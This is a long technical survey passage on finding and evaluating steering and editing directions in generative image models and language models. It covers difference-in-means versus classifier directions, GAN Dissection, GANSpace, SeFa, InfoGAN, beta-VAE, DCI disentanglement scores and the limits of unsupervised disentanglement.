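The averages are (0, 0) without glasses and (2, 0) with them, so the difference-in-means vector is (2, 0). This vector detects glasses poorly because the first number overlaps between the two groups, ranging from −3 to 3 without glasses and from −1 to 5 with them. No threshold on that number classifies more than five of the eight pictures correctly. A support vector machine classifies all eight correctly by subtracting the second number from the first, which always gives 0 without glasses and 2 with them. The normal to its boundary points along (1, −1), 45 degrees away from the difference-in-means vector.

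Adding either (2, 0) or (1, −1) to the picture at (1, 1) gives it glasses. Adding (2, 0) gives (3, 1), the activation of a picture with glasses and the same brightness. Adding (1, −1) gives (2, 0), the activation of a picture with glasses and a brightness of 0, so this edit also darkens the picture. Both edits raise the classifier's reading from 0 to 2, so the darkening can't be detected from that reading.

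The classifier subtracts the second number to cancel out brightness, which would otherwise obscure the glasses. This helps detection, but adding the same vector to an activation also changes brightness. More generally, for two normally distributed groups with the same covariance, the best linear detector is the difference in means multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives less weight to directions along which the examples vary widely for other reasons.

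The difference-in-means vector was correct here only because both groups had the same average brightness. If the pictures with glasses were brighter by 1 on average, the vector would be (3, 1), and adding it would also brighten the picture. The classifier's normal would still be (1, −1). Upchurch and colleagues warned about this problem using the example of older men with beards, and it means neither construction is always better.

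Pahde and colleagues compared difference-in-means vectors with support vector machines in real image classifiers. They added concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and computed the true direction from the resulting change in each image's activations. In every convolutional layer of the VGG16 network, on all three datasets, the difference-in-means vector was closer to the true direction, while the support vector machine better separated images with the concept from those without it.

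They then used each direction to train networks not to rely on the timestamp. This tests the direction, though it isn't steering, because it changes the network's weights. In VGG16, the share of the decision that an attribution method traced to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the difference-in-means vector, but only to 54–60% with vectors from four kinds of linear classifier. In ResNet-18, the difference-in-means vector raised accuracy on images with the timestamp from 54% to 73%, compared with at most 60% for the classifiers' vectors. But it lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%, while the others lowered it by at most two points. Pahde and colleagues recommend vectors from linear classifiers for detecting whether a concept is present.

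*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) makes the same argument for language models. It finds that difference-in-means vectors distinguish true from false statements about as accurately as vectors from logistic regression, a common linear classifier, and have more influence on the model's output. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) computes both kinds of vector and notes that paired examples help because subtraction cancels whatever the members of a pair have in common. In the made-up layer, pairing each picture with one of equal brightness would cancel brightness.

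Confounding can be severe when such pairs aren't available. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) restricts the steering vector to directions along which the target concept varies and suppresses directions that the concept shares with others. This improved on plain difference-in-means steering by up to 151% across three language models and four types of steering task. So when a difference-in-means vector serves as the baseline for a sparse feature, a weak baseline result may come from unbalanced examples.

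A detector may also depend on information that the network never uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction "dead weight" if a linear probe (a simple model that reads a property from the activations) relies heavily on it but changing the activation along it has almost no effect on the output. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looks for directions that predict when a language model will abandon its answer. In one small model, the direction predicted this significantly better than chance, with a score of 0.632, but removing it changed nothing. Removing a direction that scored 0.710 in a second model also changed nothing. In a third, removing a direction that scored 0.778 reduced the rate of abandoned answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold score, but they show why researchers have to test a direction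 by editing with it.

### Switching single units on and off

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) used the existing units of a generator's middle layers rather than constructing new directions. Each unit produces a grid of numbers, one for each region of the picture, so changing a unit moves the activation along one of the layer's own coordinates.

GAN Dissection first looked for units in an image generator that matched objects. A separate network labelled every pixel of the generated pictures as sofa, tree, door and so on, and the researchers measured how well each unit's active regions overlapped with each label. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of many colours and shapes, with an overlap score of 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match. A unit may be active wherever there are trees without causing them, so the researchers then tested for causation. They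 set groups of units to zero and, separately, to their average value where trees are present, and measured the difference in the amount of tree between the two cases. An optimisation procedure picked the 20 units out of 512 with the largest combined effect.

In 2015, Radford and colleagues had tried to remove windows from generated bedrooms in a similar way. They drew boxes around 52 windows, trained a classifier on the activations inside and outside the boxes, and switched off all 200 units with positive weights. Most windows disappeared or became doors and mirrors, but picture quality fell. Bau and colleagues used a tenth as many units and chose them by their effect on the image.

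Turning off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were just as hard to remove from bedrooms, perhaps because nearly every bedroom in the training photographs had one. The researchers also found 20 units that were active on visible flaws, which took about ten minutes. Turning these off reduced the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Turning off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human judges found the repaired pictures more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time.

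To add an object, Bau and colleagues fixed each unit at the same value in every picture. Templeton and colleagues used this method, called clamping, six years later on a sparse feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When Bau and colleagues fixed 20 "door" units at one location in pictures of churches, a door appeared if the location was on a building, and its size, angle and style matched the wall. The same values produced no door in the sky or on a tree. They traced the effect through the generator and found that it changed the final layers less near trees and sky than near buildings. The later layers can therefore make an edit fit its surroundings, or cancel it.

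Labels still limited what these methods could find. When people described the 512 units in one layer of a generator of living-room images, they agreed on a name for 201. The labelling network gave a confident label to only 154 of these. One of the units it missed was consistently active on the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, for which the network had no category.

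## Could directions be found without labels before sparse autoencoders?

Some edits need no labels because ordinary software can make them on any picture. A program can enlarge an image, slide it sideways or make it redder without any information about what it shows. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, used such programs in place of labelled examples. For each kind of edit, they looked for a single vector w that would make a generator G imitate it:

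w* = the w that minimises the average of ‖G(z + αw) − edit(G(z), α)‖²

Here edit(G(z), α) is the picture the software makes from G(z), for instance by zooming in by an amount α. G(z + αw) is the generator's picture after a step along w. If sliding a picture leaves an empty strip, the comparison leaves out that strip and the generator fills it in. For example, the generator put sky above a daisy that moved down and grass below one that moved up.

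Most of the experiments used BigGAN, a generator trained on 1,000 categories of photograph. The vectors worked better for some categories than others. The redness vector recoloured a jellyfish but not a goldfinch, and the vector that turned red sports cars blue left fire engines red. In a test of 100 categories, pictures changed more in categories where the training photographs varied more, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.59. Jahanian and colleagues also tried curved paths, whose direction depended on the current code. These gave similar results, which suggests that such changes already lay along roughly straight lines in the generator's latent space.

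These experiments used no labelled pictures, but someone had to decide in advance which edits to look for, such as zoom or redness. The method also works only for edits that a simple program can make, so it can't be used to age a face.

### Directions that are easy to tell apart

In 2020, three groups found directions using neither labels nor a target edit. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, Voynov and Babenko (2020) observed that a random direction usually changes several things at once, so the effects of different random directions are hard to tell apart. They reasoned that directions with easily distinguished effects would probably each change something different, which people might be able to name.

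They kept the generator fixed and trained two things together. One was a matrix A with K columns, each a candidate direction in the latent space. The other was a reconstructor, an image-recognition network that looks at a picture before and after an edit and predicts which column produced the change and how large the step was. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a random latent code z, a column number k and a signed step ε between −6 and 6.
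2. Generate one picture from z and another from z + εa, where a is column k of A.
3. Run the reconstructor on both pictures to get a predicted column k̂ and a predicted step ε̂.
4. Adjust both the reconstructor and the matrix to reduce the loss

L = L_cl(k, k̂) + 0.25 |ε − ε̂|

The first term, L_cl, is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reconstructor gave to the correct column. If that probability is 50% and the reconstructor predicts a step of 3 when the true step was 4, the loss is 0.69 + 0.25 = 0.94. The loss falls when the reconstructor improves or when the columns of A move to directions with more distinctive effects.

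Without the second term, training produced some columns that turned every picture into the same picture, a change that is easy to recognise but useless for editing. Voynov and Babenko also had to fix the length of the columns, since very long steps had a similar result. In some experiments they required the columns to be at right angles to one another as well.

They learned 64 directions for a generator of handwritten digits, 128 for anime faces, 200 for celebrity photographs and 120 for BigGAN. Eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision then judged the directions, each using ten random codes. A direction counted as interpretable if it had a consistent effect and changed a single, easily understood factor. The table gives the average share of directions judged interpretable. "Coordinate" means changing one number of the latent code at a time.

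| Directions | Digits | Anime faces | Celebrities | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6% | 0% | 29% | 19% |
| Coordinate | 0% | 0% | 22% | 66% |
| Learned | 47% | 26% | 30% | 69% |

For digits and anime faces, the method found meaningful directions, while almost none of the random or coordinate directions were meaningful. For celebrities, the learned directions were barely better than random ones. In BigGAN, changing the code's 120 numbers one at a time gave nearly as many interpretable directions as the method did, though they were less varied. Among the interpretable directions, 45% of the learned ones changed geometry, such as position or rotation, compared with 17% of the coordinate ones.

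The results for anime faces also show that a direction can have a distinctive effect that isn't meaningful. The reconstructor identified the correct learned direction 99% of the time, but the raters accepted only 26% of those directions. With random directions, the reconstructor was still right 85% of the time, and the raters accepted none.

Voynov and Babenko argue that earlier methods, including Jahanian and colleagues', could find only the directions that researchers expected to find. Their main example of an unexpected direction is one in BigGAN that fades the background to white and leaves the object in front unchanged. To show that it was useful, they moved generated pictures along it, labelled the pixels that turned white as background, and used the results to train a second network to pick out the main object in real photographs. The second network's average error per pixel was 0.099,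 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was competitive with other methods that also used only category labels for whole images. A labelled method could presumably find the same direction once somebody had thought to look for it, which is consistent with Voynov and Babenko's argument.

### Principal components of latent codes

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, didn't train anything. They applied principal component analysis to codes from generators that already existed. The random codes z that go into a generator are no use for this because they vary equally in all directions. Training does, however, shape the distribution of StyleGAN's second codes, w. Härkönen and colleagues computed the principal components of a million of these. The components are at right angles to one another, and the codes vary most along the first, next most along the second, and so on. The edit is

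w' = w + Vx

where the columns of V are the components and x is a list of slider settings that all start at zero. Moving only slider k gives w + x_k v_k, which is the usual addition of a multiple of one direction. The whole computation took about two minutes on a desktop computer.

BigGAN has no second code. For this generator, they computed the components from the activations of its first layer and then looked for matching directions in the space of z. If x_jk is the position of sample j along component k, the matching direction is

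u_k = the u that minimises Σ_j ‖u x_jk − z_j‖²

In a StyleGAN2 model trained on faces, the first 100 of the 512 components accounted for 85% of the variance and nearly all visible details, while the other 412 made small adjustments to shape and tone. In every model examined, only the first 20 components made large changes to shape and viewpoint.

Many components changed several properties at once. On faces, the second component turned the head and also changed the apparent gender. StyleGAN feeds w into each layer separately, so Härkönen and colleagues could limit an edit to some layers. When they applied the second component to only the first three layers, it turned the head with little other change. The eleventh component changed hair colour when they applied it to two middle layers.

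Choosing which layers to edit makes the components more useful, but a person has to search for good combinations. With 512 components and 18 layers, there are 87,552 ways to pair one component with an unbroken range of layers. Härkönen and colleagues built an interface with sliders so that people could explore these combinations and name what they found.

Some entanglement remained whichever layers the researchers chose. Making a car sportier also moved it to an open road, and turning a dog often opened its mouth. A direction for wrinkles aged adults but had almost no effect on children. The researchers visually compared their edits with those of labelled methods, including the one Shen and colleagues used for faces. They judged the results remarkably close, though their own were slightly more entangled.

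### Directions from the weights alone

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, needed neither training nor sample codes. Their method, SeFa, uses only the weights of a generator's first step, which multiplies the latent code by a matrix A and adds a fixed vector b:

y = Az + b

Moving the code by αn changes the result to

A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn

The change αAn is the same for every z. If An is zero, the edit does nothing, so Shen and Zhou looked for directions n of length one that make ‖An‖² as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero, with the length held at one, gives

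AᵀAn = λn

The solutions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA, and the eigenvalue λ equals ‖An‖². SeFa keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

For example, suppose the rows of A are (2, 1) and (1, 2). A step of length one along the first coordinate changes y by (2, 1), which has length 2.24. A step along (0.71, 0.71) changes y by a vector of length 3, and a step along (0.71, −0.71) changes it by a vector of length 1. The last two directions are the eigenvectors, and SeFa ranks (0.71, 0.71) first. For a real generator, the calculation takes less than a second.

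SeFa is closely related to GANSpace. *OptGAN* (2022) shows that SeFa is approximately principal component analysis applied to the weights instead of the latent codes. GANSpace ranks directions by how much the codes vary along them, while SeFa ranks them by how much they change the result of the first step. Both methods rely on the assumption that large changes tend to be meaningful.

To check this assumption for SeFa, ten people judged whether the top 50 directions for each of three groups of layers in five generators made an obvious and meaningful change. In the lowest layers, between 9 and 15 of the 50 did, depending on the generator. In the top layers of a generator of church images, nearly all did.

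Shen and Zhou then compared SeFa with the labelled directions that Shen and colleagues had found in Progressive GAN. SeFa controlled pose and gender about as well, and it also found directions for hair colour, hairstyle and brightness, which lacked readily available classifiers. But it found no separate direction for eyeglasses. The closest match was the direction they had used for gender, which changed the gender score by 0.55, the age score by 0.46 and the eyeglasses score by only 0.09. The labelled eyeglasses direction changed the eyeglasses score by 0.24. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses are not a large enough variation to meet SeFa's criterion.

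### Later methods and comparisons

Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021), in *LatentCLR*, kept the aim of making directions easy to tell apart but replaced the reconstructor with a contrastive objective, which pulls matching examples together and pushes others apart. For each code z_i and direction k, they computed the change that the edit causes in one of the generator's middle layers:

f_ik = G_f(z_i edited along k) − G_f(z_i)

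where G_f runs the generator up to that layer. Training raises the cosine similarity between changes that the same direction causes in different pictures, and lowers it between changes from different directions. The direction can also depend on the code.

They limited the number of directions to 32 in BigGAN and 100 in StyleGAN2 because learning too many produced repeats. In a survey of 100 people, the average participant rated 14.4 of the BigGAN directions meaningful, 10.0 possibly meaningful and 6.2 not meaningful. The headline figures of about 80% count the "possibly meaningful" ratings as successes.

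Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, pointed out that GANSpace and SeFa use only the first few layers of a generator. They extended SeFa to deeper layers using the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which a layer's outputs change with the code.

In *Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2021) compared these methods with their own contrastive method, DisCo. They used artificial images whose factors of variation, such as shape and colour, are known exactly. The scores below are mutual information gaps, averaged over 25 runs. The gap is large if one coordinate carries much more information about a factor than any other does, and its maximum is 1.

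| Method | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor | 0.086 | 0.168 | 0.097 |
| GANSpace | 0.136 | 0.121 | 0.163 |
| SeFa | 0.083 | 0.307 | 0.183 |
| Jacobian | 0.118 | 0.356 | 0.093 |
| DisCo | 0.179 | 0.512 | 0.222 |

None of the four older methods was consistently the best, and none came close to separating the factors cleanly. Scores also varied considerably between runs of the same method, with a standard deviation of 0.124 for SeFa on Shapes3D.

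Vali and Bäckström (2024), in *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization*, fit a long chain of points through the latent codes, so that neighbouring points produce similar faces, and treat each link as a candidate direction. If two neighbouring faces differ mainly in how far the head is turned, the link between them is probably a direction for rotation. In a comparison on StyleGAN2 faces, twenty people ranked the method's edits above those of GANSpace, SeFa and LatentCLR for five of seven attributes, including smile and age. Its edits were about level with GANSpace's for rotation and with SeFa's for gender.

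Vali and Bäckström also measured how strongly seven attributes changed along each direction, scaling the results to add up to one. For rotation, all four methods mostly changed the sideways angle of the head, with shares of 0.51 to 0.76. But for GANSpace's smile direction, the shares were 0.53 for age, 0.36 for race and only 0.005 for smile. This is hard to reconcile with the tests by Yüksel and colleagues, in which moving faces one way along GANSpace's smile direction lowered the average smile score from 0.74 to 0.05, and moving them the other way raised it to 0.99. The two groups used different smile detectors and step sizes, so a direction's effect may depend heavily on how far one moves along it.

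In each of these comparisons, researchers tested their own method against competing ones, and theirs usually did better. Shen and Zhou, for instance, reported that people preferred the edits made by their method, SeFa, to GANSpace's by 59% to 41%. The results also depend on which directions are tested. SeFa's face directions came without names, so Vali and Bäckström looked through the first 25 and picked the ones to test.

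### Which limits come from the method?

Shen and colleagues had used labels to find a direction in the same latent space that changed the eyeglasses score more, so SeFa's failure with eyeglasses came from its method. Any method that ranks directions by the size of their effect is likely to overlook properties that are rare or affect only a small part of the picture, even if people care about them.

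The right angles between directions also come from the method, since principal components and the eigenvectors of AᵀA are always perpendicular. This also limits the number of directions. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found that many GANSpace edits were highly entangled, and got better ones with independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the codes vary independently. Requiring right angles can help, though. Voynov and Babenko's method works with or without the requirement, and they found more varied directions with it in BigGAN.

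A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of the method from that of the latent space. Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022), in *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, applied Voynov and Babenko's method to a GAN and a variational autoencoder, both trained on chest scans with latent codes of 32 numbers. They varied the reconstructor, compared perpendicular directions with unconstrained ones, and searched for either 32 or 100 directions. Every version found the same eight meaningful directions, including rotation, width and vertical position, but the amount of entanglement varied. Requiring the directions to be perpendicular made the entanglement worse. Searching for 100 directions made the eight cleaner but added no new meaningful ones.

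The shortage in this case probably came from the models and their data, because changing the search made no difference. However, the first author, who did the labelling, had no formal training in reading medical images. Schön and colleagues acknowledge that a more experienced evaluator might have found more.

The form of the latent codes may also matter. Superposition depends on sparsity, but the random codes fed into a GAN are not sparse, since almost every number is nonzero for every picture. One can still define more than 512 directions in a 512-dimensional space, but any direction beyond the 512th may just be a combination of others.

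The generator's training data also limits which directions can be found. Most of these generators produce a single kind of picture, such as faces or churches, so their directions apply only to that subject. BigGAN is the main exception. Härkönen and colleagues found no direction that moved a face sideways, because the training photographs were all carefully aligned. They suggest that sporty cars appear on open roads because marketing photographs show them there. To test the influence of the data, Jahanian and colleagues trained a generator of handwritten digits on copies of the images that they had shifted, zoomed or rotated. Its digits could then be edited further in these ways before they broke up. The same approach failed on a harder set of small photographs.

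All of these methods need people to name the directions they find. Vali and Bäckström object that users of the earlier methods have to look through every direction to learn which are useful and what they change. Their own method reduces this work, but someone still has to look at the faces along the chain, which had up to 4,096 points. The labelled methods instead need human judgement before the search, to choose an attribute. One person can inspect 200 directions, but not the millions of features in a large sparse autoencoder.

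## What did disentangled representation learning achieve?

Voynov and Babenko, GANSpace and SeFa all searched for directions in generators that were already trained. Disentangled representation learning instead changes the training, aiming to make each coordinate of the latent code control one factor of variation. If this works, the coordinate axes serve as the editing directions, so editors don't need to search for them. A face model might have one coordinate for hair colour and another for glasses, and an editor could change either one without the other.

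The idea of disentangled representations dates back at least to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, according to *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018). Early attempts to learn them without labels did not scale well. Two later methods, InfoGAN (2016) and β-VAE (2017), worked on photographs of faces.

### InfoGAN's mutual-information term

Nothing in ordinary GAN training determines how the generator uses its random input, so one number may affect many properties of the picture. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, split the input into a short code c and ordinary noise z, and rewarded the generator for pictures that reveal c:

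min over G, max over D of V(D, G) − λ I(c; G(z, c))

V(D, G) is the usual contest between the generator G and the discriminator D, and λ sets the weight of the new term. I is the mutual information, the amount by which seeing the picture reduces uncertainty about the code:

I(c; G(z, c)) = H(c) − H(c | G(z, c))

If c takes ten equally likely values, its uncertainty H(c) is ln 10 ≈ 2.30. I is also 2.30 if the picture reveals c completely, because no uncertainty remains, and 0 if it reveals nothing about c.

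The exact value of I is hard to compute, so Chen and colleagues trained another network, Q, to predict c from the picture. I is always at least H(c) plus the average logarithm of the probability that Q gives to the correct code. For example, if Q always gives the correct code a probability of 50%, I is at least 2.30 − 0.69 = 1.61. Training raises this lower bound. Voynov and Babenko later used a reconstructor for much the same purpose with a generator that had already been trained.

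On handwritten digits, the bound quickly reached about 2.30. The ten-valued code mostly selected the type of digit. When the researchers matched each of its values to a digit, the code classified digits with a 5% error rate, although training had used no labels. Two continuous codes controlled rotation and width. Values from −2 to 2 gave sensible digits, although training had only used values from −1 to 1. On 3D faces, one code changed the face from wide to narrow, a property that earlier work using labels on the same pictures had not included.

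Some of this success came from Chen and colleagues' choice of a code with ten values for a data set with ten digits. In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) criticise InfoGAN for depending on such choices and for being unstable to train.

### The β-VAE objective

Higgins and colleagues started from the variational autoencoder, whose encoder describes each picture x with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate of the latent code z. They changed one number in its objective:

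L = E[log p(x | z)] − β D_KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Training makes L as large as possible. The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the picture from codes drawn from the encoder's distribution, q(z | x). The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far that distribution is from a fixed one, p(z), in which all coordinates are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one coordinate, the divergence is

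½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

A coordinate that doesn't depend on the picture has μ = 0 and σ = 1, and adds nothing to the loss. With β = 1, as in an ordinary variational autoencoder, a coordinate that encodes a precise value, say μ = 2 with σ = 0.1, adds 3.8. With β = 4, the same coordinate adds 15.2, so using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than that. A large β therefore limits how much information the code carries, and fine details of the picture are often lost.

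Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, suggest that a restriction on the encoder explains why coordinates should line up with factors people recognise. A limit on information doesn't explain this by itself. Some factors affect reconstruction more than others, so the model does better if it encodes them more precisely. But the encoder treats the errors in different coordinates as independent, so it can give two factors different precision only by putting them in different coordinates.

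"Understanding disentangling in β-VAE" tested which factors are worth encoding by training a model to redraw simple white shapes from their true factors, while gradually raising the amount of information it could use from 0.5 to 25 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Below 5 nats, the model used only position. Size followed at about 6 nats, then shape, and finally rotation. Position errors spoil more pixels than rotation errors. This resembles SeFa's trouble with eyeglasses, since when β is large, encoding a factor that changes few pixels may add more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error.

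### What a latent traversal demonstrates

The usual evidence for disentanglement is a latent traversal. The researcher encodes a picture, varies one coordinate, typically from −3 to 3, while keeping the others fixed, and decodes each result. This is the edit h + αv, where v is the axis of that coordinate. Setting the coordinate to the same value for every picture would be clamping.

Burgess and colleagues used traversals to compare two models trained on pictures of a blurred dot, which varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The model trained with β = 150 used two coordinates, and small steps in either moved the dot a little. The model trained with β = 1 spread position over four coordinates. Small steps sometimes made the dot jump, and some of the resulting pictures contained two dots.

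A traversal establishes cause and effect, because the researcher changes the coordinate and sees what the decoder does. But the result applies only to the starting picture, and one traversal doesn't show whether other coordinates change the same property. Someone who saw only one of the four coordinates in the ordinary model could have mistaken it for the position coordinate.

On celebrity photographs, Higgins and colleagues' β-VAE found separate coordinates for head angle, emotion and hairstyle, while an ordinary variational autoencoder mixed head angle with emotion, glasses and gender. On pictures of chairs, β-VAE found a coordinate for leg style, even though leg style was not labelled. But changing another of its face coordinates, which Higgins and colleagues present as a discovered factor, turned an elderly man into a younger woman. That coordinate is entangled by the standard Shen and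 colleagues applied to their labelled directions.

### Measuring disentanglement with a matrix

Researchers judge traversals by eye. Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed three scores, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. They trained one model per factor to predict that factor from the code, and recorded how much each coordinate contributed to the prediction.

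Here is a made-up result for three coordinates and two factors. Each column adds up to 1.

| Coordinate | Age | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c₂ | 0.5 | 0 |
| c₃ | 0 | 0.5 |

Disentanglement is calculated from the rows. Each row is scaled to add up to 1, and its score is 1 minus its entropy, with the number of factors as the base of the logarithm. The row for c₁ is split evenly across the factors, so its entropy is 1 and its score is 0. The other two rows have all their weight on one factor, so they score 1. The overall score is the average of the row scores, weighted by each row's share of the total importance, which gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5.

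Completeness is calculated from the columns, using logarithms to the base of the number of coordinates. Age depends equally on two of the three coordinates, so its entropy is log₃ 2 = 0.63 and its score is 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. Glasses get the same score. Informativeness is how accurately the code predicts the factors, regardless of which coordinates contribute.

Eastwood and Williams applied the scores to 3D-rendered teapots that varied in two viewing angles and three colour values. With linear predictors, InfoGAN scored 0.75 for disentanglement, an ordinary variational autoencoder 0.67, a β-VAE (β = 6) 0.66, and principal component analysis 0.29. Raising β did not improve disentanglement here, although Higgins and colleagues had found clear benefits on other images. None of the models represented the horizontal viewing angle with a single coordinate. The angle is circular, so codes tended to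 use several coordinates for it, some resembling sines and cosines.

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) criticizes the entropy formula with an example in which a coordinate scores only 0.6 even though it reflects one factor well and the others equally poorly, as it should.

For steering, a more important limitation is that the scores apply to individual coordinates, while an editor can move the code in any direction. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) point out in *DCI-ES* that a linear model can recover every factor perfectly from a code that scores 0 for disentanglement. Suppose c₁ is age plus glasses and c₂ is age minus glasses. Each coordinate mixes the two factors equally, but adding (1, 1) to the code changes only age. Someone with labels could easily find that direction, so disentangled coordinates would mainly help someone without labels, who would otherwise not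 know which directions to try.

### Single channels in StyleGAN2

*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) applied the DCI scores to StyleGAN2, whose training included no disentanglement objective like β-VAE's. For each layer, StyleGAN2 converts its second code w, which has 512 numbers, into style parameters that each set the strength of one channel in that layer. Wu and colleagues call the full list of 9,088 parameters StyleSpace, or S.

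They generated 500,000 faces, scored them with classifiers for 40 attributes, and used the 31 attributes that were common enough to measure.

| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z (random codes) | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W (second codes) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S (style parameters) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The attributes can be predicted almost as well from W as from S, but S comes closer to having one coordinate for each attribute. Wu and colleagues explain that changing one number in W alters a whole layer's style parameters, while changing one in S alters a single channel.

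They then looked for channels with local effects. For each channel, they computed which pixels were most sensitive to it and compared these with regions such as hair or mouth, which a separate network had outlined. Of the 6,048 channels that don't just adjust colour, 1,871 each consistently affected the same region. Different channels controlled whether an ear was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring. For each region, the researchers judged that between four and ten of the ten most localised channels made a meaningful change.

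To find a channel for a named attribute, they averaged the style parameters of example faces and looked for channels that were consistently far from the overall average. This is a difference in means, but the edit uses only the channel that stands out. They found at least one controlling channel for 16 of 26 attributes, including grey hair and gender, but none for the other ten, such as "young" and "chubby". Ten to thirty examples were typically enough, far fewer than Shen and colleagues had used.

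Wu and colleagues also tested whether each edit changed only its target. They changed gender, grey hair or lipstick by the same amount with each method and used classifiers to measure how much other attributes changed. Editing a single channel changed the other attributes less than GANSpace or InterFaceGAN did, at every strength tested. The choice of attributes favoured single channels, because the test left out attributes like "young" that had no channel. Even so, the method provided many precise controls for realistic pictures, each of them a single coordinate.

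StyleSpace also has many more coordinates than w's 512, somewhat as a sparse dictionary has more features than a layer has dimensions. The resemblance is limited, because the later layers receive each style parameter as a separate number, whereas features in superposition share the same numbers.

### Why unlabelled pictures are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can learn disentangled representations from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data. Normal distributions give the simplest illustration. Suppose a generator makes faces from two independent numbers, z₁ for age and z₂ for how heavy the glasses are, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotate them by 45 degrees:

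u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2
u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

Each new number has mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0, which makes them independent because they are jointly normal. So u has the same distribution as z. A second generator could draw u at random, rotate it back and run the first generator, and it would produce the same faces equally often. But in the second generator, raising u₁ by one unit raises both age and glasses by 0.71. Nobody can therefore determine from unlabelled faces alone, however many there are, which generator has the right coordinates.

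The theorem states that, for any distribution with two or more independent coordinates, infinitely many transformations leave the distribution unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every old one. Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that the task can be done on real data, which may have structure that a suitable assumption can exploit.

In β-VAE, the restriction that Burgess and colleagues describe, which requires the encoder's errors to be independent, can favour the original coordinates over the rotated ones. Suppose the encoder's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for age and 0.5 for glasses. After the rotation, the errors in u₁ and u₂ have a covariance of (0.01 − 0.25) / 2 = −0.12, which an encoder with independent errors can't represent. If both standard deviations were 0.1, the covariance would be zero and the restriction would favour neither set of coordinates.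 The explanation therefore works only when the model needs to encode some factors more precisely than others.

Locatello and colleagues also tested how well such assumptions work in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, using β-VAE and five related methods on seven data sets of simple pictures, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which determine a model's starting weights and other random choices in training. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. Because of the seed, models trained with a poor penalty strength often scored higher than models trained with a good one.

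Training used no labels, but finding a run that had happened to disentangle well required them, because neither reconstruction error nor any other unlabelled score reliably identified the good models. Settings chosen with labels on one data set were little help on others. When both the data set and the measure of disentanglement changed, the chosen settings did at least as well as a random choice in only 54.9% of trials.

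### Does sparsity supply the missing assumption?

Unlike a standard normal distribution, sparse data looks different after rotation. Suppose age and glasses are usually absent, so most nonzero codes look like (3, 0) or (0, 3). The 45-degree rotation turns (3, 0) into (2.12, 2.12), which has two active coordinates instead of one. A method that penalizes active coordinates will therefore recover the original axes. Independent component analysis relies on a more general version of this fact. If data are a linear mixture of independent sources, at most one of which is normally distributed, it can recover the sources up to order and scale.

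If the linear representation hypothesis holds, a sparse autoencoder has a further advantage over β-VAE, because it has to undo only a linear mixture, while β-VAE has to undo the complicated way a picture depends on its factors. But the number of features makes the sparse autoencoder's task harder. The models that Locatello and colleagues trained had ten coordinates for a handful of factors. A sparse autoencoder is trained to find many more features than the layer has dimensions, so the same activation may have several equally sparse descriptions.

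If four features in a plane have decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the activation (1.4, 1.4) has two exact descriptions that each use two features. It is 1.4 times (1, 0) plus 1.4 times (0, 1), and it is also (0.6, 0.8) plus (0.8, 0.6). This ambiguity affects editing because clamping the feature (0.6, 0.8) to zero changes the activation to (0.8, 0.6) under the second description but does nothing under the first, where that feature is already zero.

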